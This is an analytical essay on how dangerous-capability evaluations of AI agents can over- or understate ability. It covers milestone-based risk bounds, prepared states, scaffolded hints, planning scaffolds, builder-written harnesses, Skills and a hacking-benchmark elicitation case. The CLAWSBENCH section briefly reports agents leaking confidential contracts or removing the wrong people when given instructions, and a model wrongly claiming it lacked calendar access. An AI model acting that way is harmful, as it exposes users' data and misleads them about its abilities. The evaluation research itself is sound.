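If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. The probability that any given four consecutive attempts all succeed is $0.01^4$, or one in 100 million. Such a run could start at 97 places in the sequence, so the chance of completing the task is at most 97 in 100 million, or about one in a million.

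If the model keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes anywhere among the 100 attempts. The chance of that is

$$1 - \sum_{j=0}^{3} \binom{100}{j}\, 0.01^{j}\, 0.99^{100-j} \approx 1.8\%.$$

The success rates are the same in both cases, but saved progress makes completion about 19,000 times as likely. With a single save point after the second milestone, the chance of completion falls in between, at most about 1 in 21,000.

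The gap grows with more attempts. With 200, the chance of success roughly doubles to two in a million if failures reset the task, but rises to about 14% if progress is kept.

In real tasks, a failed attempt may erase earlier progress or leave it intact. An intruder who sets off an alarm may lose all access to a network, which is close to a full reset. A model that has found the memo in the archive task can write down the recipe and never has to find it again. An evaluator can often tell which case applies by asking what progress would remain after a failed attempt, and should do so before quoting any figure for the whole task.

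Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then reanalysed the "Implement paper" record, which has ten failures at each of four milestones. From it, they calculated how many attempts a model could make with its chance of completing the task still at most 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit was 169 attempts if failures reset the task, but only 10 if progress was kept. A computer-assisted proof raised the first limit to 185.

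These limits arise because 40 failures don't rule out a low success rate. A model with a true success rate of 8.8% at every milestone would still fail all 40 runs 2.5% of the time, so the failures can't exclude that rate at 97.5% confidence. If that model kept its progress after each milestone, it would have a more than 1% chance of finishing within 11 attempts.

More testing helps far more in one case than in the other:

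| Failed runs at each of the four milestones | Attempts covered if failures reset the task | Attempts covered if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

When progress is saved, the results support a guarantee over about as many attempts as the evaluator made at each milestone, so guarantees over many attempts are impractical. To show that the risk stays below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failures with resets and about 16 million with saved progress.

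The analysis also suggests how to allocate a limited number of runs. If only some milestones are followed by save points, a persistent model will eventually get through the short stretches between save points. The risk then depends on the longest stretch the model must complete without a failure, so the evaluator should divide most of the runs equally among the milestones in that stretch.

Even the limit of ten attempts depends on two assumptions that the test does not check. The first, which failed for Højmark and colleagues, is that the model has no alternative route. The second is that the model's chance of reaching a milestone in real use is never higher than it was from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. It would fail if the model learned from its failed attempts, or if successes clustered, so that one success made the next more likely.

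### When prepared states mislead

A prepared state is usually cleaner than one the model would have reached by itself, which can make the model look more capable than it is. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on a very simple task. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and checked how well it did at turn 100.

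The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong, even though the calculation was no harder. Larger models showed the same effect, but models that reason at length before answering did not, at least among the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested. For models without such reasoning, a success rate measured after a flawless history would overstate how often they succeed in a run where they have already made mistakes.

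Earlier errors can also mislead newer models. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. Performance fell by 38% on math problems and 40% on coding for strong models including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a limited reasoning budget, so some reasoning before answering may not be enough to remove the problem.

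In longer tasks, a model also has to deal with the damage its mistakes have done to files and settings. For *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), Letta had a weaker model attempt a set of command-line tasks and kept the runs that failed. Other models then took over where those runs had stopped, and completed the tasks 11.2% of the time on average, compared with 26.3% from a fresh start. Some of the drop may reflect harder tasks, since Letta kept only those the weaker model had failed. But starting with only the damaged files lowered scores, and adding the full record of the failed run lowered them further.

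The ranking also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet came first from a fresh start but third from the failed states, while GPT-5 scored only 20.2% from a fresh start but came first at recovering from failure. An evaluator who tested only from clean prepared states could misjudge which of two models is more likely to finish a long task.

Prepared states can also make a model look less capable. *ContinuityBench* interrupted agents partway through tasks and had them resume with varying amounts of information about what they had already done. Average success fell from 41.7% without interruption to 28.0% with it. A model that starts in the middle of someone else's solution may likewise waste time working out what has happened, or undo a step it doesn't recognise.

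If clean prepared states inflate the milestone rates, a limit calculated from them will be too high, and the evaluator may raise a false alarm. The limit will be too low, and the safety assurance false, if the prepared states are unfamiliar to the model and depress the rates. This second error is the greater concern when the model fails from human-written states, because it might have done better with work it had produced and understood.

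Højmark and colleagues encountered both kinds of error in the program-editing task. Only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions. Starting the second milestone from those solutions gave an estimated success rate of 0.1%, compared with one success in 100 runs under the strict rule. Starting it from a human-written solution raised the estimate to 4.3%. One success in 100 runs is too little evidence to say which estimate was closer, but the choice of starting point changed the estimate about fortyfold.

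In some tasks, prepared states are an accurate guide. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs one at a time. The researchers estimated the success rate per step by testing agents on randomly chosen steps, assuming all earlier steps had been correct. The error rate changed little as the puzzle grew. The position of the disks contains everything an agent needs to choose the next move, so a prepared position is the same as one reached by correct play. Few dangerous tasks have states that a tester can describe so completely.

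For other tasks, evaluators can use states that the model reached by itself. Statisticians call a general version of this approach multilevel splitting. They run many copies, keep those that pass the first stage, and start the next stage from copies of those that passed. Højmark and colleagues urged evaluators to borrow from the study of rare events, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) has since applied an adaptive form of splitting to rare behaviours of language models. This method works on the numbers inside the network instead of task milestones, and it produced fewer estimates of exactly zero.

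Splitting needs at least a few runs to succeed at each stage. Neither Gemini model passed the first milestone of "Implement paper" in ten runs, so neither produced a state from which to attempt the second. For the later milestones, the evaluators could only use states that a person had prepared, and they could not check whether the models would have done better or worse from states they had reached themselves.

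## Revealing the answers to early steps: IBM's scaffolded tests

To start a model partway through a computer task, someone has to prepare the files and machines. With a word problem, a tester can simply rewrite the question to state the results of the early steps. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026), from IBM Research, automates this rewriting. The name stands for Scaffolded Task Design, with "scaffolding" used in its educational sense. The paper cites Vygotsky and uses the help to find out where a model fails.

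### From a word problem to a help score

The method uses three language models. A teacher model prepares the help, a target model takes the test, and a judge model marks the answers.

1. The teacher splits a problem into steps, usually no more than six, and solves each one.
2. For a problem with $K$ steps, the teacher writes $K-1$ new versions. Version $j$ states the answers to the first $j$ steps. No version states the answer to the last step, because that is the answer to the whole problem.
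3. The teacher attempts every version. If it gets any of them wrong, the researchers discard the problem, since one of the revealed answers may be mistaken.
4. The target tries the original problem. If it fails, it tries each new version separately.
5. The score $k$ is the smallest number of revealed answers with which the target succeeds. It is 0 if the target needed no help and −1 if it failed every version.

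The score resembles the hint count in a graduated-prompt test, except that each extra point stands for a complete answer to a step.

In the paper's example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. To find her daily earnings, a model has to add (3 + 4 = 7 eggs used), subtract (16 − 7 = 9 eggs left) and multiply (9 × 2 = 18 dollars). Suppose it fails the original problem. The first new version states that Janet uses seven eggs, and the model fails again. The second states that nine eggs are left to sell, and the model answers 18. Its score is $k = 2$, and An and colleagues conclude that it can multiply but can't subtract when it also has to multiply afterwards.

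That may be right, but in the second version the model only has to double nine. The score also doesn't show whether the model could do the addition, because a model told that nine eggs are left no longer needs the fact that Janet used seven. An and colleagues acknowledge that revealing answers cumulatively makes it harder to trace a failure to one skill.

The value of $k$ also depends on how the teacher divides the problem. An appendix splits the egg problem into five steps, starting with the number of eggs laid, and the nine first appears as the answer to step three. The same model, needing the same number to succeed, would then score 3 instead of 2.

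### Results for six small models

An and colleagues tested two models each from the Qwen, Llama and Granite families, with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. They used three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Content | Problems kept | Solved without help, weakest to strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School arithmetic in words | About 1,170 of 1,319 | 78–94% |
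| ToT Arithmetic | Calculations with dates and times | 1,448 of 1,850 | 18–46% |
| Math-Hard | Difficult mathematics | 773 of 1,324 | 25–46% |

Help raised scores on all three benchmarks, and by more on the two harder ones. Granite-3.3-8B, for example, solved 470 of the ToT Arithmetic problems (32%) without help and another 616 with it, for a total of 75%.

The teacher also labelled each step with a skill, so the researchers could compare problems built from the same sequence of skills. One group of 61 ToT Arithmetic problems requires converting units of time, doing two calculations with durations, converting the units back, and writing the answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. A problem in this group might give the time Sarah takes to solve two puzzles and ask how long she would need for 12.

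| Model | Solved alone | Solved with help | Unsolved even with full help | Mean $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 33% | 0% | 1.45 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46% | 52% | 2% | 1.90 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 21% | 79% | 0% | 1.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 59% | 28% | 3.44 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 10% | 59% | 31% | 3.19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 31% | 59% | 3.68 |

An and colleagues call the unsolved problems "intractable" and suggest that solving them takes more than individual skills. But the last step in this group is only formatting, so a version that reveals the first four answers already contains the result the model has to report. Llama-3.2-3B's failure on 59% of these problems therefore can't show that it is unable to calculate with times. It may have been unable to produce the format, or it may have failed because of how the question was rewritten. In a separate test of formatting alone, it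 scored 38%, the lowest of the six models.

Some of the successes are doubtful for the same reason. The mean $k$ covers only the problems a model solved with help, which for Llama-3.2-3B means 19 of the 61. Its mean of 3.68 implies that it needed four revealed answers for at least 13 of those 19. In those cases, the model only had to put a given result into the right format, which is not evidence that it can calculate with times.

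Leaving out the problems a model solves alone can also make a stronger model appear to need more help than a weaker one. On 12 Math-Hard problems with five arithmetic steps each, Qwen2.5-7B solved 75% alone and Qwen2.5-3B solved 33%. But the larger model had the higher mean $k$, 2.5 against 2.14, because its average covered only the two hard problems on which it needed help.

### What the placeholder test rules out

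An and colleagues take the higher scores with help as evidence of which failures disappear once someone supplies the intermediate reasoning. They say the gains do not reflect improved capability. They also ran an experiment to address the possible objection that the rewritten questions simply leak the answer.

The IBM researchers took the ToT Arithmetic problems that three of the models had failed alone but solved with help. In the version that each model had solved, they replaced the revealed answers with uninformative placeholders. Accuracy fell from 100% to 7.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, 14.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and 13.3% for Granite-3.3-8B, an average of about 12%. The starting figure was guaranteed to be 100% because the researchers had selected only successes.

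The paper's main text treats this drop as confirmation that the effect of scaffolding is "distinct from information leakage". The appendix describing the experiment concludes instead that the gains came from the revealed values, not the rewording. The appendix is closer to the truth. Most of the successes disappeared when the revealed answers were removed, so the answers account for most of them, as we would expect from a leak. The experiment is evidence that simpler wording was not enough, but it can't show whether the model used a revealed answer as the basis for real reasoning or was handed nearly the whole solution.

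Even the size of the drop is hard to interpret, because the placeholders may have made many of the problems unsolvable. The teacher's instructions include an example in which Josh buys a house for 80,000 dollars and spends 50,000 on repairs, which raises its value by 150%. The rewritten question states that he spent 130,000 in total and that the value rose by 120,000, but it omits the cost of the repairs and the percentage. If a tester replaced the two revealed sums with placeholders, nobody could work out Josh's profit.

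A fairer control would keep every number from the original problem and add a list of the steps without their answers. This list would be much like the guidance in Cybench's early subtask questions. If accuracy stayed low, the evaluator could conclude that the answers were essential. If it rose, part of the original difficulty would have been working out which steps to take.

An and colleagues also tested whether the steps covered all the necessary reasoning by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the intermediate steps and their answers, but not the original question. It recovered the final answer to 99% of the problems in ToT Arithmetic and Math-Hard and 88% of those in GSM8K. This is good evidence that the teacher's steps were complete, but it also means that a strong model given the fullest help hardly needs the question. The small models were given the question too, so they had more information, though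 they were less able to use it.

The scoring also gives the target extra chances at problems it failed. The target gets one attempt at the original, but a problem counts as solved with help if it succeeds on any version. For a five-step problem, that means up to four more tries. If rewording alone gave the target an independent 10% chance of success each time, it would solve about $1 - 0.9^4 = 34\%$ of its failed problems without using any revealed answer. Repeated tries on the same problem are unlikely to be independent, so the true effect is probably smaller. Giving the target the same number of reworded questions with no answers revealed would measure it.

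The definition of $k$ doesn't require a model to keep succeeding as more answers are revealed, either. A model that solves the version with one revealed answer but fails the versions with two and three still scores 1, even though its one success may have been luck.

An and colleagues go further and call problems solved with help "learnable". They did not train any of the models, so the results don't show what the models would learn. One test would be to train a model on the skills it seemed to lack and check whether it then solved the "learnable" problems before the ones it had failed even with help.

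The experiments also differ from dangerous-capability evaluations. They cover mathematics and time problems, with no tools or dangerous tasks, and the largest target model has 8 billion parameters. The method requires clear intermediate answers and a teacher that can find them. Discarding the problems that the teacher got wrong made Math-Hard easier, which raised Granite-3.3-8B's unaided score from 37% on the full set to 46% on the remaining problems. For a dangerous task that no available model can complete, a human expert would have to replace the teacher.

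The choice of teacher mattered less. When An and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS-120B with Claude Opus 4.6 as the teacher, an average of 3.7 of each tested model's five most common trouble spots stayed the same. This makes the method more useful for finding where a model tends to fail than for estimating how capable it is.

### Skills alone and in sequence

An and colleagues also tested each step as a separate question. They concluded that such tests systematically overestimate how well a model combines the same skills. On ToT Arithmetic, calculating with durations and converting units were among the models' better skills, with scores of 42–71% and 33–70%. Yet in full problems, these were among the skills the models most often needed help with.

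This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a skill that appears in many problems will account for many failures even if models usually manage it. The multiplication rule is a more direct check. On the 61 problems, Qwen2.5-7B's separate scores for the five steps are 70%, 71%, 71%, 70% and 70%. Multiplying them predicts that it would solve 17% of the problems, but it solved 67%, only slightly less than its score on a single step. Llama-3.2-3B's separate scores predict 0.7%, and it solved 10%. All six models did better than the product of their separate scores. These 61 problems may be easier than the average problem that uses the same skills, but the figures show no sign of added difficulty from combining the steps.

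Separate tests can even underestimate a model. On GSM8K, the models scored only 11–29% at extracting numbers from a text, although they solved 78–94% of the full problems. In the extraction step of the five-step egg problem, the model must say how many eggs the ducks lay each day, and the question gives the number, 16. A model could hardly solve the full problems so reliably if it couldn't read such numbers, so the low scores probably reflect how the researchers posed or marked the separate questions.

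Newer models show a similar pattern on longer tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on workflows in which each request to a software service depends on earlier ones. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when it attempted them separately. If its failures were independent, it would complete $0.949^{20} = 35\%$ of 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, since a chain can pass even if the model fails some intermediate checks. *APIFlow-Bench* attributes the rest to clustering, meaning that a model that handles the early segments of a workflow tends to handle the later ones too.

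GPT-5.5's separate score of 94.9% still overstated how often it finished the chain, while the product of its separate scores was half the true rate. An evaluator who has only separate scores can't tell where the true rate lies between those two figures, and should run at least some whole chains to find out.

### Supplying the plan instead of the answers

Revealing the answers to early steps also makes the task shorter. A model that has every skill but loses track in long problems would do better for that reason alone. Several researchers have separated these effects by giving models a complete plan but no answers, so the models have to carry out every step but never decide what to do next.

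*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open models two starting numbers and a list of arithmetic instructions. Each instruction combined two earlier results, and the model had to report the final result. Average accuracy fell from 63% with five steps to 20% with 95 steps. When instructions could use results from up to seven steps back, instead of only the most recent ones, accuracy fell by about another 24 percentage points.

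Some of the failures were ordinary arithmetic errors, since models did much worse on multiplication and division than on addition and subtraction. With longer lists, the models also skipped more steps and more often gave no readable answer. Panda and colleagues did not test commercial frontier models or let the models use tools, so their figures measure calculation in text, not what an agent with a calculator could do.

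In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, models were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers, or only had to add them, than when they had to do both. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. When answering without written reasoning, even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 with no mistakes.

Models that reasoned before answering completed far more steps. Sinha and colleagues put all the steps into a single request and looked for the longest list each model could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. All three had the same plan, so the differences came from how reliably they carried it out.

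Small improvements in reliability can produce differences this large. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is about

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that is right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing 693. The two would score almost the same on a test with only one step left, so success after most of the answers have been revealed is a poor guide to how long a task a model could complete from the beginning.

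Sometimes a plan doesn't help. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gave models the full algorithm for the Towers of Hanoi, the disk puzzle mentioned earlier, and asked them to list every move. The models started failing at about the same puzzle size as they did without the algorithm, which suggests that they weren't failing for lack of a method. *LEAD* (2026) makes such failures easier to diagnose by asking for both the move and the resulting position at each step, so a tester can tell whether the model chose a bad move or recorded the position incorrectly.

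*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes a different kind of help, in which a system divided the 20-disk puzzle into single moves and completed more than a million of them without a mistake. The system kept the process on track, which the models in *The Illusion of Thinking* had to do themselves.

The models also did much better when they could answer with a program. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports preliminary tests in which several models, given neither the algorithm nor the answers to early steps, wrote code that solves the 15-disk puzzle with very high accuracy. An evaluator who had seen them fail to list the solution's 32,767 moves, even with the algorithm in the prompt, might have concluded that they couldn't solve the puzzle. Agents in cyber tests can usually write and run code, so an agent's failure to carry out a long plan by hand is weak evidence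 that it couldn't complete the plan.

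## Plans written by the model itself or by a stronger one

The teacher model in IBM's tests had solved every problem before the target model saw it, and the people who wrote Cybench's subtask questions knew the flags. A plan can also come from a writer who doesn't know the answer, including the model being tested. When a model is given a plan, how much of the score can be credited to that model depends largely on who wrote the plan.

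### One model in several roles

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured how much models gain from planning for themselves. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that call for web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered predictions in advance, then gave five models 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each. Every model worked in three agent scaffolds:

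- *ReAct*, the baseline, is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool.
- *Planner-Actor-Rater* gives one model three roles. The planner writes a short list of next steps, the actor carries them out, and the rater either accepts the answer or sends it back for a revised plan.
- *Planner-then-executor* has the model write a whole plan before it touches any tool. The model then receives that plan in a fresh prompt and follows it.

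The planner received the same instructions for every question, including not to answer the question. Nobody who knew the answer contributed anything. If a model in such a scaffold wrote "look for a note about how the password was made" in the archive task, it would have come up with that idea itself.

The table gives the share of Level 2 questions answered correctly, leaving out runs that a software fault cut short. The last column shows the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds if those runs count as failures.

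| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap | Gap with faulty runs as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 | 5.8 |

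The main result is the 28-point gap for Opus. An evaluator who ran only the baseline would have concluded that Opus fails nearly half of these questions, although it can answer more than 80% of them.

The exact size of that gap is uncertain because 314 runs, all with Claude models in the two planning scaffolds, ended early when Anthropic's service began to return an error code that the standard software could not read. For Opus in Planner-Actor-Rater, this affected 43 of 258 attempts. Counting all 43 as failures gives a score of 70%, and counting them all as successes gives 86%, so the advantage over the baseline is between about 14 and 31 points. The error occurred after the software had dropped earlier web addresses from the model's context, which happens in long runs. Long runs probably involve harder questions, so leaving them out may inflate the planning scaffolds' scores. In all, 15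 of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete.

The baseline also had different tools. It had a web browser that the model had to steer from page to page, while both planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Part of the 28-point gain may therefore be due to better tools rather than planning. The lesson about under-elicitation still largely holds, since tools are part of a scaffold too.

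The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of how the roles were arranged. Opus scored almost the same with both. When the model wrote the whole plan first, Gemini scored 11 points higher and Haiku 26 points lower. On the easier questions, writing the whole plan first cut Haiku's score to 23%, half its baseline score. Haiku had to commit to a plan before seeing any search results, and no rater sent its answers back, but Starace did not test which of these caused the drop. Sweller and colleagues found that guidance can hinder skilled learners, whereas here the weakest model's score fell most, and the guidance was its own plan.

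#### Do stronger models need less help?

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Within the Claude family, results on the easier questions matched this prediction after excluding faulty runs, with elicitation gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of the three. Starace therefore rejected the prediction and concluded that the gap is "not guaranteed to shrink as models improve".

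That wording is appropriately cautious. GPT-5.5, which had the highest baseline score on the harder questions, gained the least from the other scaffolds, as predicted. Haiku's gap is partly due to one of the planning scaffolds lowering its score, whereas Opus gained from both. One explanation Starace offers is that a strong model has little room to improve on easy questions and more on hard ones. If so, poor scaffolds will probably understate capability most when strong models attempt hard tasks, as they do in most dangerous-capability evaluations.

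Starace had also planned to let the models reason at length before answering, but switched this off to save money. A model that reasons first may plan without being told to, so the planning scaffolds may have restored planning that ordinary users of these models would have had anyway. The gaps could be smaller with reasoning on.

### Harnesses built by a stronger model

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong models write the software around weaker ones. They call this software a harness, another word for an agent scaffold. The strong model is the *builder* and the weak one is the *target*, whose weights never change. An experiment ran as follows:

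1. The builder received a set of rules, a way to call the target, and 195 sample questions with their answers.
2. It wrote a harness, tried it on the sample, studied the errors and revised it, typically over about five rounds. The harness could contain anything from prompts to programs that answered questions directly.
3. A person ran the finished harness on the full set of 3,900 questions, with no further help from the builder.

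The questions came from four tests of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Qian and colleagues did this 72 times with various builders, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini was the target in 57 of those runs.

GPT-5.4-mini scored 49% by itself. With a harness it averaged 76%, and all 57 runs beat the unaided score. The best run, which used a harness written by GPT-5.5, reached 91%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 62% without a harness, so treating 91% as GPT-5.4-mini's own score would rank it far above the larger model.

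#### How much of the work the target did

Suppose a story says that Maya left her keys in a drawer and someone moved them while she was out. Where she will look depends on whether she saw the move. In BigToM, one of the four tests, the wording often makes this so clear that a program can search for it. Builders noticed this in the sample and wrote programs that answered such questions without using the target.

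For 18 of the runs, Qian and colleagues recorded how often rules and code answered questions instead of the model. In the best run, they answered 86% of the questions. In another, which used a harness written by Claude Opus 4.7, they answered every question, but the run's score of 88% is still listed as a result for GPT-5.4-mini. Across the 18 runs, scores tended to be higher when code answered more of the questions.

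Qian and colleagues describe the builder as a "compiler of task competence". It works out the task's structure once and writes it down, so the target only has to carry out what is left. Another of their experiments supports this description. With Opus 4.7 as the builder and GPT-5.4-mini as the target, they varied only how long Opus reasoned while writing the harness, and the score rose from 71% at the lowest setting to 86% at the highest. The target was the same throughout, so the 15-point gain came from the builder.

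They also suggest that harnesses mainly recover "latent competence" in the target, because the gains were largest where the target had done worst. But a program that replaced the target would produce the same pattern. If the program gets 90% right whatever the target can do, a target that scored 50% gains 40 points and one that scored 80% gains 10. On BigToM, GPT-5.4-mini rose from 50% to 89% in the matched comparison and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 49% to 92%, as one would expect if both relied mostly on the same kind of program.

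Some of the gain reflects the target's own ability. Every harness made sure that the answer came in a readable format, and most told the model to reason before answering. An evaluator could add such measures to any task without knowing anything about theory of mind. In a control experiment, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 68% with a harness it built itself, compared with 88% with harnesses built by GPT-5.5. By this rough measure, the target could have achieved half of the 39-point gain on its own, and the other half came from the stronger builder. Even the first half depended on 195 questions with answers, which a model attempting an unfamiliar task would not have.

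A harness can also lower a model's score. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the stronger target, did worse with a harness than without one in 9 of 20 pairings of builder and test. Its average still rose from 76% to 87%, but nearly all of that gain came from BigToM. On one of the tests it had scored 98% unaided, so extra rules could do little except lower its score.

The 91% would still be the right figure for a risk assessment of what a person with access to both models could do. It would then describe the pair, and crediting it to GPT-5.4-mini alone would overstate what that model can do without the stronger model's plan.

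### What the writer knew

People can also write instructions for a model, and whether we can still learn about the model from its score depends on what those people knew about the test. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested "Skills", folders of written procedures, templates and scripts that an agent can consult while it works. Its 87 tasks cover fields from finance to cybersecurity, and each comes with Skills written by people.

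Several precautions were meant to keep a Skill from becoming "a hidden answer key". Contributors wrote the Skills independently of the benchmark, for a whole class of problems. Automated checks rejected any that contained a task's file names, special numbers or expected outputs, and the task instructions did not specify which Skill to use. For the archive task, these checks would allow a guide to how offices tend to construct passwords but reject a note that the recipe is in the facilities memo.

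Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, human-written Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. This gain probably overstates the typical benefit, because Li, Liu and colleagues discarded tasks on which the Skills made no measurable difference. For three of the combinations, they also had the model write its own Skills before attempting the task. The table shows those results alongside Qian and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4-mini.

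| Tested model and test | Score without instructions | Change with the model's own | Change with someone else's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, theory of mind | 48.8% | +19.3 points | +38.7 points (written by GPT-5.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, SkillsBench | 43.0% | −8.1 points | +18.2 points (written by people) |
| GPT-5.5, SkillsBench | 46.8% | −11.3 points | +19.7 points (written by people) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SkillsBench | 36.0% | −11.5 points | +24.8 points (written by people) |

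In every row, the model did better with someone else's instructions than with its own. On SkillsBench, its own instructions lowered its score. Sometimes the agent never opened the files it had written or spent effort on them that the task needed, and some files contained errors stated as fact. GPT-5.4-mini, by contrast, may have gained because it could test its harness on questions with known answers and fix what failed. Haiku's one-shot plans on GAIA, like any plan written without testing, had no such check.

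Other results are less clear-cut. In an earlier version of SkillsBench, cited in *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent Skills, self-written Skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points. In *SkillEvolBench* (2026), fixed human-curated Skills did worse on average than none, while a model's own Skills helped very slightly if it updated them constantly. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) is more relevant to dangerous capabilities because it used 15 hacking challenges. Agents succeeded in 35 of 45 attempts without written procedures and in 38 of 45 with a curated set, a difference that could easily be chance. Expert instructions evidently help only when they contain something the model lacks.

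An evaluator therefore has to ask who wrote the plan and whether the writer had seen the task or its answer. If the tested model wrote the plan from the task description alone, the whole result is the model's own work. If an outsider who never saw the task wrote general guidance, the result shows what the model could do with a good manual, which a real user may well have. A plan by someone who has seen the solution can contain that solution, even if the plan sounds general.

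### When the model lacks operating instructions

A model given only a bare prompt can score near zero for reasons that have little to do with its ability. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, built imitations of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, documents and file storage, and gave agents office tasks in them through a command line. In OpenClaw, an agent scaffold that works with many models, all six models completed 0–8% of the ordinary tasks when given only the task, and 39–63% with two kinds of added instructions.

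The first addition was a manual that gave the command syntax, required settings and common patterns of use for each service, with more detailed pages the agent could open if needed. The second was a page of ten general rules. Five covered safety, such as not leaking confidential information, and five covered thoroughness, such as processing every item instead of the first few, or trying something else after three identical requests.

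Almost none of this was a solution to any task, but without it, the models did not know what was available to them. Between 39% and 65% of the unaided runs ended within three steps. Claude Opus 4.6 reported that it had no calendar access, although it had the tools, and in other runs the agents made up commands that caused over a thousand errors. With both additions, the share of runs in which the models gave up early fell to 7% or less. Li, Choe and colleagues call the unaided scores an "information floor" rather than a capability floor. In METR's terms, these failures were spurious, since general instructions fixed them.

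Two other comparisons support this. GPT-5.4 completed 1% of the tasks in OpenClaw without instructions but 30% in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, which has built-in tool descriptions. The stronger models also needed only one of the two additions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0% to 58% with either the manual alone or the ten rules alone. The rules also name the commands for email, documents and messages, so Sonnet's main problem may have been not knowing that these commands existed.

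Even here, operating instructions and hints overlap somewhat. Under one rule, an agent whose task mentions a schedule, a calendar of days off and Slack discussions should read all three before acting. One of the 44 tasks is to reorganise an on-call rota from those three sources, so for that task the rule amounts to subtask guidance. The rule did not help, since no model completed the task under any condition. Li, Choe and colleagues also derived the rules from failures on these same tasks, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

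The unaided runs were also misleading about safety. In a separate group of 24 tasks, an agent could do harm, for instance by sharing confidential contracts or removing the wrong person from a channel. The six models took unsafe actions in 0–4% of attempts without instructions and 7–23% with them. Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 23%. It had looked safe because it could not do the tasks without instructions. An evaluator who used only the bare prompt would have reported that the model was both incapable and harmless.

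### A hacking test from 2024

An older case shows how this kind of mistake affected a dangerous-capability evaluation. By the end of 2024, these were the published results on InterCode-CTF, the high-school-level hacking exercises mentioned earlier:

| Testers | Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Creators of InterCode-CTF, 2023 | GPT-4 | 40 of 100 |
| Google DeepMind, March 2024 | Gemini 1.0 | 24 of 81 |
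| EnIGMA, September 2024 | Not the same set-up as the others | 72 of 100 |
| Palisade Research, December 2024 | GPT-4o, with plans by o1-preview | 81 of 85 |

Turtayev and colleagues (last row) criticised earlier evaluations for suggesting that language models had little hacking ability. They concluded that those evaluations had not reached the models' full capabilities. The table alone can't prove this, because the rows differ in model, number of attempts and which unsolvable tasks the testers left out.

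Turtayev and colleagues' own runs with GPT-4o are better evidence, since the model and the 85 tasks stay the same. In the original software, which allowed ten actions per attempt, GPT-4o solved 26 tasks with one attempt at each and 43 with ten. They then let it see everything it had done so far, gave it more turns, installed common security tools, and told it to write down a thought before each action. When it also wrote its own plan, it solved 79 tasks with five attempts at each. It thus went from solving half of the tasks to solving 93% of them with half as many attempts, and none of the changes gave it information about a particular task.

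No single component explains the rise. When components were removed one at a time from the best version, restoring the original way of reading the model's commands caused the largest loss, eight tasks. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have come from incorrectly formatted commands.

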